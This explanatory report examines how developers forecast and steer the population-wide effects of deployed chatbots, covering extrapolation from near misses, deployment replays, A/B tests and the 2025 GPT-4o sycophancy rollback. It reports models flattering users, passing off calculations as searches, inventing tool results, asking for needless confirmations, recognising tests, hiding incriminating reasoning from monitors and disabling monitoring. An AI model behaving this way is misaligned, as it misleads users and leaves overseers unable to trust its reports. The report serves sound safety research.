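# Developers' ability to control and predict the collective effects of widely deployed AI systems

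## Collective effects, and the tools developers have to foresee and shape them

Developers, the organisations that train AI systems and decide how to release and update them, now work at a scale where even rare behaviours occur many times. A behaviour that occurs in 1 conversation in 100,000 will occur about 10,000 times in a billion conversations. OpenAI's ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. At one conversation per user per week, it would reach a billion conversations within a week. In the United States, about half of adults use AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026).

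A collective effect is a change in a population (its opinions, habits, markets or language) that results from many people using AI systems, whether or not it shows in any one person. It can be good or bad. If millions of people let the same model edit their letters, regional turns of phrase might fade from written English, though no single writer would notice a loss. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, make a related distinction between the primary effects of AI, which are a model's immediate outputs, and the secondary and tertiary effects that follow as people change how they work and organisations change with them. Most testing covers only the outputs. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, had already called this an "evaluation gap", because the usual methods examine the model alone and leave out its interaction with people,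 other AI systems and society.

### Why tests on single users can miss a collective effect

One of the three main reasons is probability. If a behaviour occurs with probability p in each conversation, the chance that n conversations contain no instance of it is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1/100,000, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing. Testers would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one instance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem, in which a model may give only safe replies in a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information among billions of requests. The typical user is then no worse off, but a hospital or a police force may notice the effects.

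Many users share one model, and with it the model's habits. Suppose 10,000 people each ask a different human adviser how to invest a pension, and each adviser leans towards or away from shares by around 5 percentage points, at random. The leanings mostly cancel, so the average across all the advisers will typically be off by about 5/√10,000, or 0.05 points. If all 10,000 people instead ask the same model, and it leans by 5 points, the advice to the whole group is off by 5 points. Someone reading a single conversation probably wouldn't notice a lean of that size. People's choices may also become more alike, which researchers call homogenisation. OpenAI acknowledged a version of the problem in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* in 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, writing that "a single default can't capture every preference".

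Finally, people react to one another and to the system. One job applicant who polishes a cover letter with a chatbot may gain an advantage. If every applicant does so, employers learn less from cover letters and may stop reading them, so the effect on hiring is not the effect on one applicant multiplied by the number of applicants. Reactions also build up over time. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that others cannot be trusted. Each reply may be sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, but together the replies gradually make other explanations harder to consider. They offer this as an illustration and state that it is not evidence that the pattern occurs in every system. A prediction can also change the thing it predicts because people act on it, an effect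 called performative prediction.

### How developers build a chatbot and rank a feed

Developers first train a chatbot's base model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later stages for ChatGPT. The company fine-tunes the base model on a broad set of ideal replies written by people or existing models, then applies reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring replies more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. Among other things, the signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour. The developer shapes the chatbot's manner by adjusting the signals and then looking at the result, rather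 than by specifying it reply by reply.

The finished model also gets a system prompt, which is text the developer places at the start of every conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company uses it to give its chatbot Claude up-to-date information and to encourage certain behaviours, such as discussing topics factually, and that it revises the text from time to time. A revision needs no retraining, so developers can very quickly change what every user receives. This method is also easy to misuse. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made false statements about a "white genocide" in South Africa for several hours in reply to unrelated questions. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reported that xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt.

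A chatbot also changes after its release. In about a year, OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Each involved new training, and often many small adjustments that staff tested separately and then combined.

A social media feed depends on a feed-ranking algorithm, the program that chooses which posts a user sees and in what order. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* sets out four steps:

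1. The system gathers the posts that a user's friends, groups and followed pages have shared, leaving out those flagged for breaking Meta's rules.
2. It reads signals about each post, such as who created it and how many of the user's friends liked it, and a lightweight model cuts the pile to about 500.
3. Further models predict how relevant and valuable the user will find each post.
4. The system gives each post a score and sorts the posts by it, with some adjustment so that, say, several videos do not appear in a row.

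Recommended posts from strangers and advertisements come in separately. Meta puts the number of prediction models at more than 100. They estimate, for example, how likely a user is to comment on a post, to share it, or to find it "worth your time", a judgement that the company also asks about in surveys. A much simplified score might look like this:

score = w₁ × P(comment) + w₂ × P(share) + w₃ × P(worth the user's time)

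Each P is a predicted probability and each w is a weight that the company chooses. Raising w₁ would move posts that provoke comments up the feeds of more than two billion people. The weights on a chatbot's reward signals work similarly, except that they apply during training, while the feed's weights apply each time someone opens the app. In both cases the developer sets weights on proxies for what it wants, and any effect on the population is indirect.

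### The developer's levers and instruments

Steering means changing a system so that the population using it changes in an intended direction. A chatbot developer has five main levers for it:

- Training alters the replies that the model tends to give, through the choice of examples and reward signals.
- The system prompt adds standing instructions to conversations and takes effect without retraining.
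- Defaults settle which model, tone and features people get if they change nothing.
- Access limits settle who can use a system and when: OpenAI offered its model GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).
- Rollback withdraws a new version and puts an earlier one back.

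For foreseeing and detecting effects there are four instruments:

- An offline evaluation runs the model on a fixed set of prompts, with no live users.
- A deployment simulation, or replay, gives past users' conversations to a new model and measures how it responds.
- A live test, usually an A/B test, gives some users a changed version and compares them with the rest.
- Monitoring follows what happens in real use after release.

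Only live tests and monitoring involve people who can respond to the new model. In a replay, past users have already written their side of the conversation, so the method cannot show how users would adapt to the model. Replays can also miss rare behaviours. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI says it does not expect its replays to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, a rate that would still mean 5,000 cases in a billion messages. Monitoring often captures only part of how people use a model. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, does not follow users from one conversation to the next, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone acted on Claude's advice.

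### Grades of prediction and of control

A claim that developers can predict a collective effect may mean three things. The weakest version is that they can name the effects that will occur. A stronger version is that they can also say whether an effect will grow or shrink, and the strongest is that they can say how large it will be.

OpenAI's researchers judge their replays by a similar set of increasingly demanding tests, and their results show why it helps to consider each test separately. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Across all the types tracked, replay predicted the right direction for 84 per cent of these changes. Sizes were harder to predict. The typical forecast was off by a factor of about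 1.5, which is good, but some were far worse. For one kind of misbehaviour, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the rate after release was 35.2.

To forecast a collective effect, a developer must know what people will do with a model's replies as well as what the model will do. Even the direction of the effect can be unclear. Li and colleagues point to week-long studies in which people felt temporarily less lonely after using AI companions. A population with many such users might still be no less lonely after ten years, since some of them might see less of their friends.

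Developers also have different degrees of control. They may be able to cause a change, to cause only the change they intended, or to undo a change afterwards. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is an example of the first without the second. OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and completed it the next day, so it could clearly change what a very large number of people received. The update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, but it also unintentionally made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or of the users' own interests. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that the combination may have made the model more sycophantic.

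OpenAI undid the change to the model fairly well. It altered the system prompt late on 27 April to soften the behaviour and started a full rollback the next day, which took around 24 hours. But if a user had quit a job or broken with a relative because of a flattering reply, restoring the old version of GPT-4o would not have reversed that. Nor does a rollback undo a habit that has spread through a population, and the longer a version has been in use, the more of these lasting effects there are.

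### Why evidence from social media matters

Much of the best evidence on such effects comes from social media, where platforms and outside researchers have run long field experiments on large numbers of ordinary users. In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people by chance to a treatment group, which gets a changed version of the platform, or a control group, which keeps the old one. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything else. If they later differ by more than chance would explain, the change caused the difference.

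Let Y(1) be what a person would do with the new version and Y(0) what the same person would do with the old one. That person's treatment effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both, but the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the average treatment effect across the population.

The collective effect of a new version is the outcome if everyone had it, minus the outcome if no one did. The difference between the treatment and control groups in an experiment matches this effect as long as each person's outcome depends only on the version that person has. The two can differ when there is interference, meaning that one person's treatment affects another's outcome. For example, if a new ranking leads treated users to write angrier posts, and people in the control group read them, both groups become angrier and the comparison understates the effect.

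Research on social media feeds has found roughly similar reactions. Li and colleagues cite work in which users who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage became more likely to express it later, and adapted to the norms of their networks. They also cite a study of adolescents in which the link between social media use and momentary well-being was positive for some, negative for others, and small or absent for the rest. That study does not establish causation, but it is a good reason to examine how effects differ between groups, because an average treatment effect can be near zero while sizeable groups gain and others lose.

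It is unclear how far such findings carry over to chatbots, which write their own text, whereas a feed selects and orders posts, most of them by human authors. A feed can show only what someone has already written, so part of its influence comes from what authors learn to produce. A chatbot can write a reply to an objection the user has just raised. It can also draw on what users tell it directly about their fears and plans, and, where memory is on, use this in later sessions. Li and colleagues hypothesize that these features may tie observation and influence together more closely than a feed does, but they have not measured the difference.

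Most conversations with a chatbot, however, are private, with no audience to reward a user for outrage, and they affect other people only through what the user later says or does. An effect measured in a feed experiment could be larger or smaller with chatbots, so its size shouldn't be applied to them directly. The experiments are more useful as a guide to which mechanisms to look for, how long to look, and how often a platform's expectations about its users were right.

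## Forecasting how often a new model will misbehave

Before a release, a developer has no users to observe, so it has to base its forecasts on tests of the model. The usual test is an offline evaluation with a few hundred or a few thousand prompts. Its failure rate is a poor guide to real use, partly because testers tend to choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble, and partly because a rare failure may not occur in the test. Two newer methods address these problems. One extrapolates from near misses in a small test to the worst prompts among a much larger number. The other, deployment simulation, counts failures in replays of real conversations.

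### Extrapolating from near misses

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get different replies. Out of 10,000 requests for a poison recipe, it might refuse 9,999 and answer one. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, p, which in this example is 0.0001. A test that takes one reply per prompt would almost certainly record a pass. But p measures how close the prompt came to a failure, so it is informative even when every reply in the test was safe.

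Testers can estimate p by sampling many replies to the same prompt. If they are interested in one particular sentence, they can instead calculate p from the probabilities that the model gives to each successive word, which is much cheaper. The forecast then takes four steps, with natural logarithms throughout:

1. Testers measure p for each of, say, 1,000 prompts of the kind that users will send.
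2. They convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of prompts that score at least ψ. The highest score of 1,000 counts as roughly 1 in 1,000, the second highest as 2 in 1,000, and so on.
4. They extend the line to a larger n. The worst of n prompts should score about ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back into a probability of p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

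Jones and colleagues' formula for ψ in the last step has the wrong sign before b. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct formula.

The straight line is an assumption based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, their distribution approaches one of three standard shapes as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume it is the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is nearly straight at high scores, and then check how accurate the resulting forecasts are.

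Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has p = 0.000001 and the worst in 1,000 has p = 0.0001. Their scores are −2.626 and −2.220, so ten times as many prompts add about 0.405 to the highest score. In the formula, a is about −5.68 and b about −19.5. Going from 1,000 prompts to 100,000 is two more tenfold increases, which raise the score to −1.409 and p to about 0.017, or 1.7 per cent. Someone who tried each of the original 1,000 prompts once would be unlikely to see a failure, but an attacker who found the worst prompt in 100,000 and sent it 100 times would have about an 81 per cent chance of getting the recipe at least once.

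To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model without the usual refusals write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used small random subsets to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts, for two versions of Anthropic's Claude and their base models. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average. This error is less serious than it sounds, because the probabilities range over many orders of magnitude and 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. A minority of very large misses must therefore account for much of the average.

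They compared this with a simpler log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts instead of a line to the highest ten. The baseline was off by a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the straight line.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when users send n different prompts once each. If pᵢ is the probability that prompt i produces a failure, this chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20, and the log-normal baseline was off by a factor of about 300.

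Those tests drew the small and large sets from the same pool of prompts and never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. A forecast for billions of prompts would have to extrapolate much further. Schwarzer and Niekum examine three sources of error. Chance variation in the ten highest scores tends to push the forecast up, which fits the fairly low share of underestimates that Jones and colleagues found. If the true line is curved, the forecast can be too high or too low. Real use may also include a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks, which pushes the forecast down. The last problem seems serious. Schwarzer and Niekum took real users' prompts from a public collection, kept those with a toxicity label, and forecast the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst case was too low for all eleven models.

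Their remedy is to fine-tune the model itself until its worst cases lie closer to the line. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version that changes the model as little as possible cut it by a factor of about 3. They trained only models far smaller than the leading chatbots, and warn that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer.

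### Replaying past conversations

Deployment simulation suits misbehaviour that is common enough to count. Williams and colleagues carry it out in five steps:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, keep each conversation up to that message, and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
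3. An automated audit searches these replies for new types of misbehaviour.
4. They fix a list of types and a set of grading instructions, and another model grades every reply. If 20 of 100,000 replies contain harassment, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
5. After release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the two rates.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. The 20 categories include 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as hate and help with violent crime, and 9 others, such as invented facts and false claims to be working in the background. The study used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results may not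 hold for those uses.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which used real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave ("challenging prompts"). Across nine kinds of disallowed content and three changes of model, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92 per cent) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54 per cent). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremist content, where neither the old nor the new model had failed any of the tests, so the results gave no direction.

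Results on challenging prompts are also a poor guide to how often a model will misbehave in real use. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, the failure rate on challenging prompts about non-violent crime fell from 7.7 per cent to zero. Williams and colleagues had fitted a line relating such test results to real rates for earlier models, and it predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had predicted 12.0. A model can handle the known hard cases and still fail on ordinary messages that the tests leave out.

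The simulation's other forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied widely in quality. The table gives some of them, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Type of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
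| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Presenting a calculation as a web search (calculator hacking) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted a large change in the first three rows. In the other four, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given a more accurate forecast. For calculator hacking, the simulation predicted a decrease, but the rate tripled, which made the forecast 21 times too low.

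Averaged over all 20 categories, the simulation was no more accurate than this "same rate as last time" forecast. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. The average also depends heavily on the most common types of misbehaviour, and the simulation would have been slightly more accurate than the forecast if made-up facts were excluded. Predicting large changes is more useful, because a developer already knows the old rates. But the developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, and a large predicted change may be an artefact like the one for calculator hacking.

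The evidence that the method works is good, but most of it comes from forecasts that the team made after the models were already in use. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 just before its release in March 2026. In April, before looking at the real rates, they replaced these with forecasts from a more realistic simulation. The original forecasts were not clearly better than the challenging prompts at predicting sizes, since a lead as large as theirs would arise by chance about 13 per cent of the time. For the revised forecasts, the figure was 0.6 per cent, or about 5 per cent after the team corrected an error that had weakened the challenging prompts' forecasts. The results for the earlier models are all retrospective.

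### Where the errors come from

A replay can differ from real use because the new model runs in a different environment or because it gets different prompts. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own real use. The prompts then matched real use, so a gap between the replay and the real rate pointed to the environment. They then compared this replay with the one on GPT-5.2's conversations to isolate the effect of older prompts.

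The environment caused most of the largest errors, apparently including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the software they used to generate replies differed from the live product's, a mismatch they have since fixed. If they are right, the method should become noticeably more accurate.

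Environments are harder to copy when the model acts on outside systems, for example by editing files or sending messages. Letting an unreleased model take these actions could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead used a second model to simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. A judge model compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. Once the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some outside services, this rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

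Using older prompts hurt the forecasts less, though GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out only about three months apart and people could use them in much the same way. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden jump in a model's capabilities. For the typical category of misbehavior, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt and other adjustments may explain some of this variation, but it suggests that a forecast can go out of date within weeks and that developers should replay their most recent conversations.

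OpenAI doesn't share its users' private conversations, so outside researchers would need a substitute. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to release. Replaying about 100,000 of these conversations gave rates of misbehaviour that were typically within a factor of three or so of the real ones, even though WildChat is an unpromising match for current use. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted of a single greeting. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking in the replay, at a rate similar to the real one, although the older models in WildChat had never done it.

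In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75 with recent private conversations and 2.44 with WildChat. The WildChat replay predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category with 64 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Sheahan and Carroll found the replay weakest for misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat but increasingly common in real use. An outsider can therefore make a rough forecast for ordinary chat, but would do much worse with these newer uses.

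### When a model recognises a test

A forecast can also be too low if a model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behaves better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of sessions from standard tests as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It also labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests, and OpenAI puts the figure at 5.1 per cent for replayed conversations. In standard tests for deceptive or rule-breaking behaviour, GPT-5.2's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) referred to grading or oversight in 62 to 76 per cent of cases, compared with 0.12 per cent in real use.

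Replays are harder to tell from real use because a real person wrote the prompt, but a later model appeared to recognise them more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's staff on GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitoring model flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission or disabling monitoring systems, in 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of Sol's. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of the tasks, against 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original sessions.

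When OpenAI removed every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had 57 per cent fewer severe flags. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's lead, though unstated awareness might. In its own tests of Astra, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found signs of awareness in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

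The monitor also relied on Astra's chain of thought to judge whether a reply was misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. So part of the fall in flags could be due to Astra revealing less in its reasoning rather than behaving better. The same problem would affect forecasts of other types of misbehaviour. To decide whether a model has lied, for instance, a grader may need to know what the model had worked out before it replied. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from their grader, the average error of their forecasts grew only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled for replies that conceal uncertainty.

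### From replies to people

Both methods forecast what a model will write, not what people will do with it. GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional dependence in 32.1 of every 100,000 replies, which would be about 321,000 in a billion. The forecast was a third of that, but even a perfect forecast would not have shown how many people became dependent on the chatbot or saw less of their friends. Those numbers could be small if most people ignore such replies, or large if a few users receive them every day.

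The choice of categories further limits the forecasts. Each category is a fault that a grader can recognise in a single reply, so a slight bias in pension advice would go undetected. None of the 20 categories covers ordinary sycophancy, the fault in the April 2025 GPT-4o update. The replays also stop after one reply. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from simulating several turns, but they were estimating the rate of faults in single replies. To forecast effects that build up over many replies, they would need a longer simulation with a realistic simulated user.

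Developers could address some of this with deployment simulation, which OpenAI notes could estimate any property of a model's behaviour, not only misbehaviour. A developer could replay a million conversations and measure the average political lean of the replies, how often they recommend the same few products, or how much their wording has converged. This would be a useful forecast of the pressure a new model puts on its users, although it wouldn't predict how much the users change in response.

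Both methods assume that future prompts will resemble past ones, which is the harder problem. Jones and colleagues didn't test cases where they differ, and point out that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. They suggest repeating the extrapolation after release with the prompts the model actually receives, which would help with gradual change. Williams and colleagues mention that new tools, world events and the seasons may also shift prompts. A new ability can change them suddenly. If a chatbot could file a tax return for the first time, few of last month's conversations would contain that request, so replaying them would reveal little about how often it makes mistakes on tax returns. The replay also wouldn't show what else people ask for once they trust the chatbot with their taxes.

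## Testing a change on a small share of users

To find out how people respond to a new model, a developer has to let some of them use it, usually in an A/B test.

### How an A/B test works

A company might give the new model to a random 1 per cent of users and use another 1 per cent as the control group. For a week or two, it records the same metrics for both groups, such as how many people return the next day. It then checks whether the difference between the groups' averages is larger than chance would explain.

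Large groups make this check very sensitive. Suppose 50 per cent of the control group and 50.3 per cent of the treatment group return the next day. With a million people in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.14 percentage points, so the new version almost certainly brought some people back. With 10,000 people in each group, that margin would be about 1.4 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

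Platforms with over 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to more than 100,000 of these tests a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). In September 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy Statsig, a testing platform it had been using, for $1.1 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Statsig had a "central role" in how OpenAI releases products, according to OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig*.

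An A/B test reliably measures a change's effects, but only on the metrics the company chose, over the weeks the test lasted, while nearly everyone else still had the old version. Forecasting a collective effect requires extrapolating to other outcomes, longer periods and wider use, and each extrapolation can introduce errors.

### The GPT-4o update that users preferred

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o did well in its A/B test. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the company chose the update, drawing on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidate versions with slightly different training recipes and narrowed them down to the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Some users then tried these. They preferred the replies of one version, which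 staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Part of the explanation is that OpenAI trained the update with an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A modest change in the signals' weights could be enough to favour flattery. Suppose an honest reply to a weak business plan scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 40 per cent of the total, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.72. At 50 per cent, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.70, and training makes replies like it more likely.

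The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it relied partly on the same ratings. OpenAI's small tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that has learned to earn approval by flattering people will also do well in a test that measures approval. The offline evaluation results were generally good too, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy, although its guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

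The only warning came from people who had talked to the model at length. Before a release, OpenAI's staff do what they call a "vibe check", and members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. Three employees told the newspaper that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but says they were more concerned about tone and style, and that no one explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. In both accounts, the company weighed the testers' unease against the good results with users, and launched.

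Users began to complain almost immediately. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Two days after finishing the rollout, OpenAI decided to withdraw the update, and it changed the system prompt to soften the update's effects until the rollback was complete.

People in the test liked a model that the public mocked, possibly because the loudest critics were untypical and most users would have gone on liking it. Another possibility is that praise loses its value once people learn that everyone gets it. People in a small test have little chance of meeting others with the same version, but after the launch users could compare replies online and notice that ChatGPT was calling all of them geniuses. If the second explanation is right, part of the reaction depended on how many people had the update, and no test on a small share of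 users could have produced it.

The rollback was also less complete than it appeared. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March that was among "the last couple of" updates its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. A developer that rolls back to a saved version of a model has to take its bad traits along with its good ones.

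### What OpenAI changed, and what it still measures

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B test results look good. It also promised to add an optional early test phase, give its testers' judgement more weight, and test for sycophancy before each release.

OpenAI had put some of this into its products by August. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a score for sycophancy that the company used as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the average score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. OpenAI then measured sycophancy in a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, and found it 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users. The offline and live tests thus both showed a drop. An A/B test can detect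 sycophancy quite well if the developer measures it, although a grader that resembles the training score may miss the same problems. In October 2025 the company added baseline tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

Daily return, the other metric that had favoured HH, remained important. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) puts less emphasis on time spent and clicks than on whether people get done what they came for. The company also tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But this measure counts someone who returns every day to learn Spanish the same as someone who returns because the chatbot agrees with them about their family. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that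 set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

A company that keeps choosing the version with the best retention may end up with a model that is good at retaining people, even if nobody intended it. The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* speculates that a model might even learn that it must do well in such tests to be released, and behave accordingly in training. But ordinary selection would be enough to cause problems, as HH showed. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

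Rare harms would be hard to find even with better metrics. From a sample taken after the release of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 out of 800 million people. Suppose a new version raised this to 0.08 per cent, or 80,000 more people. In a test with 10,000 users in each group, there would be, on average, about seven cases in one group and eight in the other. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase, each group would need about 1.2 million people. The company would also have to look for such signs, and in spring 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for psychological distress.

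### Effects that take longer than the test

OpenAI said after the rollback that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Few companies can measure long-term results before deciding on a launch. Sigerson and colleagues based their study on a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Typical tests last between three days and three months, and a survey of 13 organisations found that most tests last two weeks or less. Companies therefore rely on surrogate metrics, short-term measurements that stand in for long-term outcomes. A company might use a week of clicks, comments and return visits to predict how a new ranking will affect the number of daily users in six months. A chatbot developer may have a similar problem when it adjusts a model or a system prompt.

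The simplest surrogate is the metric of interest itself, measured over a shorter period, and the experts found it surprisingly hard to improve on. Most of them thought that a change which helps at first rarely turns out to be harmful later. An analysis of 200 A/B tests at Netflix found that the launch decision would have been the same at two weeks as at two months in 95 per cent of cases.

This is good evidence that short tests are useful for ordinary product decisions, but weaker evidence about longer-term effects. Two months is a short time, and agreement on whether to launch is easier to achieve than an accurate estimate of an effect's size. Companies also tend to stop tests that start very badly or very well, so there is less evidence on how large effects develop. Sigerson and colleagues describe systematic public evidence as scarce.

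The size of an effect often changes even when its direction doesn't. When Pinterest tested notification badges, the gain in daily users shrank from 7 per cent to 2.5 per cent. On the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more or fewer advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. The experts estimated that on social media, a change in ranking takes about a month to reach half of its long-term effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size along a simple exponential curve, the share visible after t days is

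1 − 2^(−t/30)

which gives about 15 per cent after one week and 28 per cent after two. A test could then report a small effect correctly and still miss most of what was coming.

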